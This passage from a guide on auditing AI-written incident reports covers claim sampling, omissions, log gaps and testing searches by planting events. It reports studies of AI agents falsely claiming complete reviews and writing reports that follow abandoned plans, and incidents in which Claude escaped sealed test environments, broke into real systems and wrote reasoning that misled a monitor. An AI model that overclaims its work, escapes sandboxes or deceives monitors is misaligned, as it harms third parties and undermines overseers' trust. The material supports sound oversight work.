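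Checking only suspicious claims doesn't show how common errors are. Suppose the engineer picks 20 suspicious claims and eight are false. The company then knows that its reports contain at least eight false claims, but it can't conclude that 40% of all its claims are false, because the engineer chose those 20 for looking bad. If all 20 had been correct, the other claims could still have contained errors, since the engineer may have been suspicious of the wrong things. The PCAOB accordingly allows auditors to select specific items that are unusual or prone to error, but not to project the results to the whole population.

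The two methods work well together. The engineer can remove the suspicious claims from the list and check all of them, and the company can then draw a random sample from the rest. To estimate the total number of errors, it adds the errors found among the suspicious claims to the estimate for the rest, as it did with the fully checked group in the table. If the random sample has as many errors per claim as the suspicious set, the engineer's suspicions aren't a useful guide to where the errors are.

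### Why 600 claims can be worth 240

Picking claims at random from all 300 reports is inconvenient because the checker has to open a different set of logs for almost every claim. It is quicker to pick 100 reports at random and check six claims in each, but those 600 claims provide less information than 600 picked individually from all 300 reports.

Errors tend to cluster within a report because one misreading of an incident may produce errors about the cause, the scope and the recovery. The checker therefore learns less from finding a second error than from finding the first.

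Statisticians measure bunching with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two claims from the same report are no more alike than two from different reports, and 1 if every report is either entirely right or entirely wrong. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough* (2026) gives the effect on an average taken over m items from one cluster, which here means m claims from one report:

Variance = (σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

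The first part, σ² ÷ m, is the variance if the claims were independent. The part in square brackets is the design effect, which shows how much bunching increases it. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

Effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With six claims per report and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. The 600 claims are worth 600 ÷ 2.5 = 240 independent ones. Spreading the same amount of checking over more reports makes it worth more:

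| How the checker selects 600 claims | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 from each of 300 reports | 1.3 | 462 |
| 6 from each of 100 reports | 2.5 | 240 |
| 20 from each of 30 reports | 6.7 | 90 |

Checking more claims in the same reports soon adds little information. If each report is treated as a cluster, its effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation within the cluster (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, 2025). With a correlation of 0.3, one report counts as at most about 3.3 independent claims, however long it is.

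Checking several claims per report may still be the better use of time. Suppose it takes an hour to open and understand the logs for one incident and ten minutes to trace each claim. Checking six claims from each of 100 reports would take 200 hours. Checking one claim from each of 240 reports would provide about as much information but take 280 hours.

Ignoring the design effect makes results look more precise than they are. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear. Its 8,830 responses came from only 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, which gave a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. The paper reports that its published margins of error are about 2.3 times too narrow.

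A sample with no errors needs the same adjustment. *VeRA* (2026) describes a system that generates new versions of mathematics problems. Experts checked 209 generated versions and found no errors. If the versions were independent, we could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1.4%. But they came from 149 families, and versions in the same family share the program that computes their answers. Counting each family once raises that upper limit to 2.0%.

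The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a company would have to estimate its own from a first round of checking. There is some evidence that errors bunch only weakly. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) marked each fact in a model's long answers as supported or unsupported, and found almost no link between an error and the chance of further errors later in the same answer.

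However, that test compares each fact with the average for its own answer, so it can show whether errors sit close together within an answer but not whether some answers have many more errors than others. The design effect depends on the latter. In the coding reports that Yang and colleagues checked, errors do seem to be concentrated in some reports. One claim in five was unfaithful and each report had about six claims, so if errors were independent, only about a quarter of the reports would have had none (0.8⁶ = 0.26), but 63% had none. Differences in report length could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

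The *AgenticFinBench* figures also suggest that errors bunch together in certain answers, though less clearly than they first appear to. When errors are rare, most answers have none, so a few answers will contain a large share of the errors by chance alone.

### Mistakes that a larger sample cannot fix

All these calculations assume that the checker judges every claim correctly, an assumption Rivest states openly. Auditors use "sampling risk" for the risk that a sample is unrepresentative, and "non-sampling risk" for the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason. Checking more claims reduces only sampling risk. A checker who mistakes collection times for event times will make that mistake whether they check 59 claims or all 6,000.

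A clean sample is less convincing when the checker misses errors. If the checker catches a fraction s of the false claims, the tolerable rate p in the sample-size formula becomes s × p. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) applies this to people and AI models checking for flaws in tests of AI agents. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of cases are flawed, a perfect checker needs 59 clean cases. One that catches 80% of flaws needs about 75, and one that catches half needs about 119.

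This adjustment works only if the checker has some chance of catching each error. A model that always accepts "healthy" as proof of recovery will miss every false claim of that kind, however large the sample. Asking the same model again doesn't help much either. In tests described in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

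The company can estimate how often its checker is wrong by having someone else repeat some of the work. *Between the Commits* used AI to judge the coding agents' statements, and a researcher then rechecked 200 verdicts that had reported a problem and 200 that had not. Only the second group could reveal problems the AI had missed. The researcher and the AI agreed on 98.2% of plain facts, 96.6% of root-cause diagnoses and 93.3% of proposed fixes.

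Sampling a report's claims cannot reveal what the report leaves out, because an omitted event has no claim to sample. The PCAOB notes a similar limit in auditing: confirming the debts in a company's accounts will never reveal debts that the company failed to record. To find omissions, a reviewer has to sample events from the log and check whether the report includes them.

### When one false claim decides the matter

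If the company checks 299 random claims and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its claims are false. But dozens could still be false, and one of them could be "Nobody accessed customer data". That error would matter to customers whose details were stolen, however low the average error rate.

The objection is correct, and auditing standards already allow for it. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, and to sample only from the rest. The company should likewise check every claim that could decide whether it notifies customers, pays compensation or leaves a dangerous system running.

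Comparing the time a check takes with the time an error wastes supports this. In an experiment from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer receives a short financial brief that may contain one wrong figure. Checking the whole brief takes 27 minutes, and missing an error wastes 10 hours (600 minutes). A full check is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%.

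The more harm an error would do, the smaller the chance of error that justifies a check. Suppose it takes half an hour to check who read the customer data, and a false assurance would create 1,000 hours of work for the company. The check is worthwhile if the claim has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being false, and few claims by any author, human or AI, are more reliable than that. A restart time that takes ten minutes to check and would take an hour to correct is worth checking only if the chance of an error is above 1 in 6, so sampling is enough for claims of that kind.

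This approach requires recognising the decisive claims in advance, which can be difficult. The alert time in claim 3 looks minor, but the true delay of 5 minutes 41 seconds breaks the contract if the company has promised a customer that an engineer will hear of any outage within five minutes. Randomly sampling the supposedly minor claims offers some protection, because the checker can note what would have followed if each sampled claim had been false. If several turn out to be decisive, the company is using the wrong criteria and should sort the claims again.

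## What the report leaves out

Suppose the raw log of the invented incident contains one more entry. At 02:19:40, while looking for the cause, the on-call engineer deleted a database table to free disk space. The table held 1,900 orders that nobody had processed yet, and the incident report does not mention the deletion. None of the report's seven claims would lead a checker to this entry, so the checker could trace every claim, correct every error and still approve a report that omits the most damaging event of the night.

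A completeness test could catch omissions. The checker takes entries from the log, decides whether a fair report would include each one, and only then looks for it in the report.

### Choosing which entries to test

The log has 417 entries, including the deletion, and 412 of them are login failures. If the checker drew 20 entries at random, the chance of drawing the deletion would be 20 in 417, or about 5%. It is better to group the entries into events first and count the 412 failures as one event. That leaves six events, few enough for the checker to test them all.

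In a log with thousands of different events, the checker also has to sample more heavily from entries with serious or permanent effects, because they are rare. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched 355,942 actions by coding agents for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder or overwriting the shared copy of the code, and found 1,148 (0.3%). A random sample of 59 actions would have about a 17% chance of including at least one, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of 928. Listing all the irreversible commands and checking those first is much less work.

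Searching the logs by keyword can miss serious entries. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find out how often models had refused a task. The search found a few cases, but when they read the transcripts they found clear refusals that used none of those words. A search for "delete" would likewise miss a database command that begins with DROP or TRUNCATE.

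Severity labels don't reliably show which omitted entries matter, because they usually reflect whether an operation went wrong, not how much it changed. A database may log a successful deletion as routine information and every harmless retry as an error. A checker can search the log for commands that destroy data, change permissions or move money, then read a random sample of the other entries to find out what the search missed.

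### What a fair report has to include

Every summary leaves out most of the log, so an omission is a fault only if it matters to someone. Financial auditors call an omission material if it could reasonably change a decision that a reader makes by relying on the accounts. The same standard works for incident reports:

| Event in the log | Does a fair report need it? | In the invented report |
|---|---|---|
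| Password rotated | Yes, as a possible cause | Included |
| 412 login failures | Yes, as a total with start and end times | Total included, start time omitted |
| Engineer alerted | Yes, because the delay may need fixing | Included, with the wrong delay |
| Orders deleted | Yes, because the loss is permanent | Omitted |
| api-1 restarted | Yes, briefly | Included |
| api-2 restarted | Yes, briefly | Included |

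By this test, the report leaves out two material facts, the deletion and the time the login failures started. If the report doesn't mention the deletion, nobody will contact the customers whose orders were lost. Readers also need the start time to work out that the login failures lasted 14 minutes 39 seconds, which could decide whether the company owes compensation. The report doesn't need to list each failure, because the total covers them.

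Whether an omission is material depends on the reader. An engineer who wants to prevent the next outage may need to know which server failed first, while a customer doesn't. An omission can also be material because it changes the meaning of a sentence in the report. If the report leaves out that orders were lost, "Service had fully recovered by 02:25" would mislead a customer whose order no longer exists, even if every server was working by then.

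The checker should decide what a fair report needs before reading the draft, because fluent writing can make the draft's selection of events seem natural. If two people do this separately, they can also see how far they agree. The absence of log entries from api-3 needs a different test, because a sample of log entries can't include an event that left no entry.

### How much of a session an agent's report mentions

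Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in 5,115 coding sessions. They matched each claim in an agent's closing report to at most one action in the tool-call record, then calculated the share of actions with no match:

Omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions)

The average omission rate was 0.906, so a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. Where a claim named a file or command, software matched it to the first action involving it. A language model matched most of the other claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked the model's matching by hand and found it lenient towards the agents, which would make the measured omission too low, if anything.

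However, the matching rule pushes the figure up because each claim can match only one action. A sentence such as "I updated all twelve settings files" would count as mentioning one action and omitting eleven. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. A report with those numbers has an omission of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, however good it is. The measured median was 0.949. Much of the result therefore comes from reports being short, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich partly acknowledge.

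They also tested how well a reader could reconstruct the work from the report alone. A model read only the report and listed the actions it implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. The instructions told it not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the number of actions of each type with the real record and calculated an F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented actions:

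F1 = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions in the reconstruction + actions in the log)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Over 5,289 sessions, the average was 0.202 and the median was 0.143. Length also limits this score. Suppose an agent read 40 files, made 10 edits and ran 9 commands, and the model inferred only one read, two edits and one command from the report, all correctly. The score would be 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13.

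Both measures give the same weight to opening a file and permanently deleting one. A low score therefore shows that the report cannot replace the log, but not that it left out anything a reader needed. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not report how many of the 1,148 irreversible commands the agents mentioned, which would be more useful to know.

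### When a report follows the plan instead of the work

An agent that drops a step may still write its report as though it had followed the original plan. To look for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of the six action types. They compared two sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Two formulas use this length:

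- Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ steps in the plan
- Repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ steps in the report

Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order and 1 if it carried out none. Repair is positive if the report resembles the plan more than the log.

For example, an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, makes the edit and stops, then reports that it completed all three planned steps. Two of the three planned steps happened, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so repair is (3 − 2) ÷ 3, also 0.33.

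In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it.

Part of this pattern comes from the formulas. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair cannot be above zero. As an agent drops more of its plan, the maximum possible repair value rises. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, but the adjustment does not remove this effect. Pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much repair rises even when the report has no connection to the session.

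The measure is also coarse. It has only six action types, so editing the wrong file looks the same as editing the right one. A report with four claims can receive only a few different scores. An alternative formula gave positive repair in 73.1% of sessions instead of 38.7%, though Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich explain why length biases it. They also stress that the result does not show intent or that the agents were wrong about outcomes.

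A checker can still use a plan to list the planned steps that have no matching log entry and see whether the report implies that they happened. For an outage, the plan may be a runbook, the company's written procedure for a task. Suppose the runbook for changing the database password ends with a test login from each of the three servers. A report that the engineer "rotated the password following the standard procedure" implies three successful logins, but the invented log contains none.

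### "We looked and found nothing else"

Some reports make a claim about their own completeness, such as "We reviewed the logs and found no other affected systems." The reliability of that claim depends on the search, so anyone checking it has to find out which records the search covered and how often it would have detected a problem in them.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested how accurately AI agents describe their own searches. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each with 100 to 519 files to review. In one, the agent checks a billing service's code for security risks. In another, it decides which items on a software team's list of outstanding work are urgent. The agent writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped the review. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs.

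Smyth and colleagues calculated coverage from the output of the agents' tool calls. For each file, they listed the lines that appeared in no other file in the task, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and spacing. They counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the tool output. Seeing the file's name in a folder listing was not enough. If the agent had delegated work to subagents, the files they read counted too.

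This test is generous, because reading one line out of hundreds counts as touching a file, yet agents touched every file in only 32.1% of runs. For the eight proprietary models, even the largest set of files filled at most 76% of the context window, so lack of space does not explain the result.

For the other 774 runs, a separate model compared the agent's brief with the list of untouched files and judged how honestly the agent had described its coverage. Smyth and colleagues repeated these judgments eight times, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases.

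| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the third and fourth groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

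The last column measures the harm the gaps cause. Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four serious defects in each task, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. They recorded every line a reader would need to identify each defect. They then confirmed that a model could find the defect from the relevant files alone, that it reported nothing after they repaired the defect, and that no smaller set of files was enough.

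Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed an even larger share, though their readers knew about the omission. This was partly because many of those runs came from a task on mathematical proofs, where errors were harder to spot. The mix of tasks also differs between the other groups, so the false claim may not account for the whole difference.

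Agents did not always report the defects they had read. When all the necessary lines had appeared in the agent's tool output, the agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when at least one line had not. Some agents that read a faulty proof wrote out the faulty step in its correct form, then certified that they had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory. A model that has seen many password rotations could make the same mistake with a log and describe the usual sequence of events instead of the one the log records.

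In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of misleading incomplete reviews fell from about 276 to 183 out of 600 because far fewer reviews were incomplete, although the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

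The five tasks are too few to give a general error rate. Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They designed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus.

The coverage method works well for server logs because timestamps make most entries unique. If a model writes "We reviewed the logs of all three servers" but none of its queries returned a line from api-3, the claim is false or at best misleading. The checker should also read the queries, because the returned lines don't show whether the model searched api-3's log and found no matches or never searched it.

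### Anthropic's search for incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a much larger search. On July 23, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether Claude models had done anything similar during security tests. By the next day it had found three incidents. In each, Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off and had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic reported on July 30 that it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs where Claude could have obtained internet access, and that the earliest dated to April.

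There was a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. To disclose the first three quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts (records of test runs), and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on September 9, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

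Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully could not have revealed an incident in a transcript that was missing from the set. A search can fail at other stages too, and the shares multiply:

Share of incidents found = share in the set searched × share that the filter passes on × share that the reader recognises

Suppose the set contains 95% of the incidents, the filter passes on 90% of those, and the reader recognises 90% of the incidents it receives. The search then finds 77% of the incidents (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9), even though each stage works fairly well.

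After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the software flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

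This result is much stronger than the first because the set was more than 3,000 times as large. But Claude never reviewed the other 98.1%, so the result depends on the filter having flagged every transcript in which Claude reached the internet. The wording is suitably narrow because it doesn't rule out less serious cases.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. If it caught only half of all such incidents, it would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). At 95% confidence, finding four out of four shows only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. Even that figure may be too high, because people had already found these four by other means, and incidents that are easy to find once tend to be easy to find again. Anthropic's staff also knew what the four looked like when they designed the search.

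METR (2026) worded a similar statement about its own tests more cautiously. It said it had done "an initial scan" and "currently" had no evidence that agents had hacked third parties, and it promised a more detailed update. This wording makes clear that the search was preliminary. A final incident report should also state which records were searched, for what period, by what method, and what share of known cases the method finds.

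### Planting known events to test a search

The last of those figures is the hardest to get because serious events are rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* estimates that measuring the share of problems a search finds takes about 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten contained a problem, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to collect that many. This method would not work with only four known incidents in 481 million transcripts.

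Planting events gets round this. Someone who is not running the search adds known events to a copy of the records, leaving the raw log untouched, and keeps a list of where they are. The share of planted events that the search finds is an estimate of the share of real ones it would find. If it finds all of them, the number planted determines how much that proves:

| Planted events, all found | Lowest share the search could be finding, at 95% confidence |
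|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Suppose the company wants to know how many destructive commands its engineers ran during last year's outages. A checker plants 20 such commands in copies of the logs, and the search finds 16 of them, or 80%. If the search also finds eight real ones, the best estimate of the true number is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10, so about two are still missing. With only 20 planted commands, the search's true detection rate could be as low as 60%, in which case about five are missing.

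Without a test like this, the company shouldn't assume that a search works. *Automated Transcript Analysis* compared AI models with human reviewers at finding four kinds of flaw in AI tests. A single model found between 17% and 93% of the cases that people had identified, depending on the model and the flaw. When a case counted as found if either of two models flagged it, the range narrowed to between 61% and 93%, but there were more false alarms.

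Planted events can be easier to find than real ones, which makes a search look better than it is. For example, if every planted deletion uses the word "delete", a keyword search will find them all. Planted events should therefore vary in form, and some should be hard to spot. *Automated Transcript Analysis* used planted flaws to develop its search but left them out of the published scores.

A test on known incidents can also show why a search fails. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the records of its three original incidents. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public site while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor, also a language model, treated this claim as true and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results,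 the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning would not help every search. In another incident, the monitor flagged only the model's written statement that it had caused harm, and none of the tool calls or results. It may be safest to search twice, with and without the agent's commentary, and to follow up anything either search flags.

It also matters where the test events are planted. If Anthropic had planted incidents among the 141,006 transcripts in its first search, the search might have found every one without revealing the missing set. To test whether the set is complete, someone has to create the event at the source. A company could start an ordinary test run in which a program visits a harmless web page that the company owns, tell nobody on the search team, and see whether the search finds the visit.

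Planting can also test the model that drafts the reports. The company could add a deletion like the one at 02:19:40 to copies of 20 past logs, have the model write a report on each, and count the reports that mention the deletion. If five omit it, the company knows to check every log for deletions itself, even when everything in the report is accurate.

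## Events that never reached the log

Two claims in the invented report are still undetermined: claim 5, that api-3 was unaffected, and claim 6, that nobody accessed customer data. A completeness test cannot settle them because it starts from log entries, and no entries came from api-3 or recorded who read the data.

Heinzl and Nissl distinguish "a logon was recorded" from "a logon occurred". The absence of a log entry disproves only the first claim. To conclude that no logon occurred, a checker has to assume that the log is complete for that system and period, state that assumption, and find out whether it holds.

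### Six reasons for a missing entry

| Why there is no entry | Where a checker can look |
|---|---|
| The event did not happen | Records that would be different if it had |
| The system does not log events of that kind | The logging configuration at the time; a test event |
| A filter discarded the entry | The filter's rules; the unfiltered file on the original machine |
| The entry never arrived at the central log | Gaps in sequence numbers; missing heartbeats; the original machine's file |
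| The entry expired | The retention setting; the date of the oldest surviving entry |
| Someone deleted the entry | Gaps in sequence numbers; a record of the deletion; copies held elsewhere |

A log looks the same whether an event never happened or the system does not record that kind of event. To tell these cases apart, the checker needs the logging configuration from the time of the incident. The current settings may differ, because engineers often turn on more logging after an outage.

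A product's documentation is not a reliable guide to how its logging is configured. Datadog found that changes to certain settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not generate the log events described in Microsoft's documentation. It is safer to make a harmless change of the same kind and see whether an entry appears. The test shows how logging works today, so the checker also has to confirm that nobody has changed the configuration since the incident.

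Filters tend to discard the most common events. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a system for tracing attacks through logs, gives the example of file reads and writes, which produce so many entries that software filters or merges them, sometimes wrongly. Reads of customer data are also very common on a busy service, so filters are likely to target them. The paper's other causes of missing records include devices whose logs nobody collected and intruders who remove evidence. Analysts can sometimes reconstruct a missing link from other fields, such as the command that started a program.

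Expiry and deletion usually leave different patterns. Expiry removes all of a source's entries from before a certain date. If a company keeps entries for 30 days and the oldest is three days old, something else removed the rest. A gap between older and newer entries also suggests a cause other than expiry. Some logs have a size limit instead of a time limit and overwrite their oldest entries when full. If an outage produces a flood of error messages, they can overwrite the entries from when it began.

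### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

Some programs number their log entries. If the central log holds api-2's entries 50417, 50418 and 50422, three are missing from a known stretch of time. The numbers don't show what those entries contained, but api-2's own disk may still hold them. If it does, they either failed to reach the central log or disappeared from it afterwards. A gap can be harmless, because some programs reserve a number for an operation and then abandon the operation.

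The checker has to find out which software assigns the numbers, because entries lost before they are numbered leave no gap. This can happen if api-2 filters its entries before numbering them, or if the central log numbers entries on arrival and some are lost on the way. Numbering also can't reveal a loss at the end of a log. If api-2 had stopped sending after entry 50418, its log would look complete until another entry arrived.

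Heartbeats can distinguish an idle server from one that is down or not logging. A heartbeat is an entry that a program writes at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. Suppose api-1, api-2 and api-3 each send one every minute, and the company stores them in a separate file. Between 02:05 and 02:30, the file has regular entries from api-1 and api-2, with short gaps for their restarts, and none from api-3. A healthy but idle server would still have sent about 25 heartbeats. So either api-3 was down or its logging had failed, and its lack of log entries cannot support the claim that it was unaffected.

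The gap in api-3's entries also affects claims 1 and 2. Api-3 stopped sending entries at least five minutes before the password rotation, so the rotation cannot have caused the gap. A network fault might have cut off api-3 first and the other servers' database logins later, which the checker can test as an alternative to claim 1. Claim 2 needs a qualification because the log supports 412 failures on api-1 and api-2, but api-3 may have had hundreds more.

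A heartbeat from the logging software shows only that this software is running, and the service may have stopped passing entries to it. Heartbeats can also keep arriving while entries are being lost, since a fault that loses one entry in three would let most heartbeats through. If each heartbeat includes a count, such as "214 entries sent since the last one", the receiver can compare it with the number of entries that arrived.

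CloudTrail, which records actions in a customer's AWS account, has a stronger version of this. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service produces a signed file every hour that lists the past hour's log files and a hash of each. Each signed file also includes the previous one's signature, so the files form a chain. A customer can use the chain to detect a missing log file, or to show that CloudTrail delivered no log files during a given period. A period without log files doesn't prove that nobody did anything, because CloudTrail records only the kinds of action its settings cover.

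Entries can also arrive late. Heinzl and Nissl treat the result of a search about a past period as final only when no more entries from that period can arrive. If the servers hold entries for up to six hours when the network fails, a search at 03:00 cannot rule out a failed login at 02:15, but a search after 08:15 can if the six-hour limit is correct. A late entry could overturn the finding that no logins failed on api-3, or change a count, but it would not overturn the finding that api-1 restarted.

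### Records from outside the log

A record can sometimes show that an event did not happen. If api-3 shows an uptime of 41 days at 03:00, it did not crash or restart at 02:10, and the missing entries need a different explanation.

The company's load balancer, which sends customers' requests to the three servers, keeps its own record of the replies, and that record may show what api-3 was doing. If it shows normal replies from api-3 at 02:15, the server was working and only its logging had failed. If it shows errors, those errors contradict claim 5.

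A computer's operating system may also keep traces that an intruder has overlooked. *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (2026) examines two such traces on Windows: Prefetch files, which help programs start faster and also show which programs ran, and the USN journal, which lists changes to files. Neither depends on the event log, so both can survive when an intruder clears it, though an intruder with enough privileges can take extra steps to remove them too. An investigator who relies on the cleared log alone may see only that someone cleared it.

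### How much silence proves

The value of a missing entry depends on the detection probability, d, which is the chance that an event of a given kind, had it happened, would have left a record in the logs examined. The calculation also needs a prior probability, p, for how likely the event was before anyone looked at the log. If the log never records events that did not happen, Bayes' rule gives:

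P(event happened | no record) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

The numerator is the probability that the event happened and left no record. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the event did not happen.

If p = 0.2 and d = 0.95, then in 1,000 nights like the one in the example, an intruder reads customer data on 200. The log records 190 of these intrusions and misses 10. On the other 800 nights there is nothing to record, so 810 nights have no record. An intruder was active on 10 of those 810 nights, or 1.2%.

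| Detection probability (d) | p = 2% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The top row describes claim 6. The database did not log reads of customer data, so d is 0, and a search that finds nothing leaves the probability unchanged, no matter how many times an AI repeats it.

The assumption about false entries matters little. If the log wrongly recorded an intruder on 5% of quiet nights, the 1.2% would become 1.3%.

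The weak point is p, the probability of the event before the log is checked, because it is usually a guess. A checker can avoid relying on it by working with odds, since a missing record multiplies the odds of the event by 1 − d. With d = 0.95, the odds fall to a twentieth of their starting value, whatever that was. A report can therefore give d with the reasons for it and let readers supply their own p. The same formula shows how high d must be to rule out an event to a chosen level. To bring a 20% suspicion below 1%, the company needs a log with a detection probability of at least 96%.

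The probability d that the log records an event can depend heavily on the event's size. Suppose that, to save money, the database keeps a random one in 100 of its read entries. It then has a 1% chance of recording an intruder who reads a single customer's file. An intruder who reads 500 files one at a time goes unrecorded with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so d is 99.3%. A log with no trace of an intruder is therefore good evidence that nobody read hundreds of files, but it is almost no evidence that nobody read one.

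### When the same fault stops the logging

For d, the checker needs the chance that api-3's login failures would have reached the central log while api-3 was in trouble. That chance may be far lower than on ordinary nights, when api-3 might deliver 99.9% of its entries, because the same trouble may have stopped the logging. For example, a network fault that cut api-3 off from the database could also have cut it off from the central log. Since api-3's heartbeats are missing as well, d for that period is close to 0. Two of the three servers failed, so a reasonable person might have put the chance that api-3 failed at 80% before seeing its log, and the empty log is no reason to lower that figure.

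Intruders are a harder case because they have a motive to stop the logging. Suppose the database logs 99% of reads on a normal night, but the checker thinks there is an even chance that an intruder with an administrator's account could switch the logging off. The detection probability is then 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.5. For p = 0.2, an empty log leaves an 11% chance that someone read the data, compared with 0.2% using the normal-night figure.

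Heinzl and Nissl add that flaws in the timing of audit software can allow an intruder to delete or delay individual records without switching anything off. Software can also drop entries without any tampering when it reaches its capacity, which is more likely during an outage than during a quiet period.

A second log raises the detection probability if it fails for different reasons. With detection probabilities d₁ and d₂ and independent failures, at least one log catches the event with this probability:

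d = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

If one log catches 50% of events, another catches 80%, and they miss events independently, together they catch 90%. Finding no record in either log would then lower a 20% probability that an event occurred to 2.4%. But if both logs pass through the same collection software, they can fail together, and their combined catch rate may be no higher than 80%.

### Two gaps in Microsoft's security logs

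In September 2024, Microsoft lost part of the security logs that its cloud customers use to detect intruders. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* reports that a fix for Microsoft's log collection service triggered a bug in the monitoring programs that upload log data. Some of these programs began malfunctioning at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and, two weeks later, introduced a workaround that involved periodically restarting the programs or their servers. The workaround was only partly effective, and some of the data is permanently lost.

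The affected records included sign-ins to Entra, which manages user accounts, and alerts in Sentinel, a security monitoring product. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* dates the loss from 2 to 19 September. Because the workaround was only partly effective, a checker should also be wary of entries from the following days.

Partial losses are harder to notice than silence like api-3's. A customer who searched the sign-in log for 10 September might have found thousands of entries and no obvious gap. If the fault had removed half of that day's sign-ins at random, finding none by a stolen account would have reduced the probability that one had occurred only from 20% to 11%.

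Checking another Microsoft product would not always have helped. The security products Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud received Entra's logs through a service called Azure Monitor, and those logs had gaps too. Customers could not rely on a warning either. Cybersecurity Dive quoted a Microsoft vice president, John Sheehan, saying that the company had contacted every affected customer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and received no notice.

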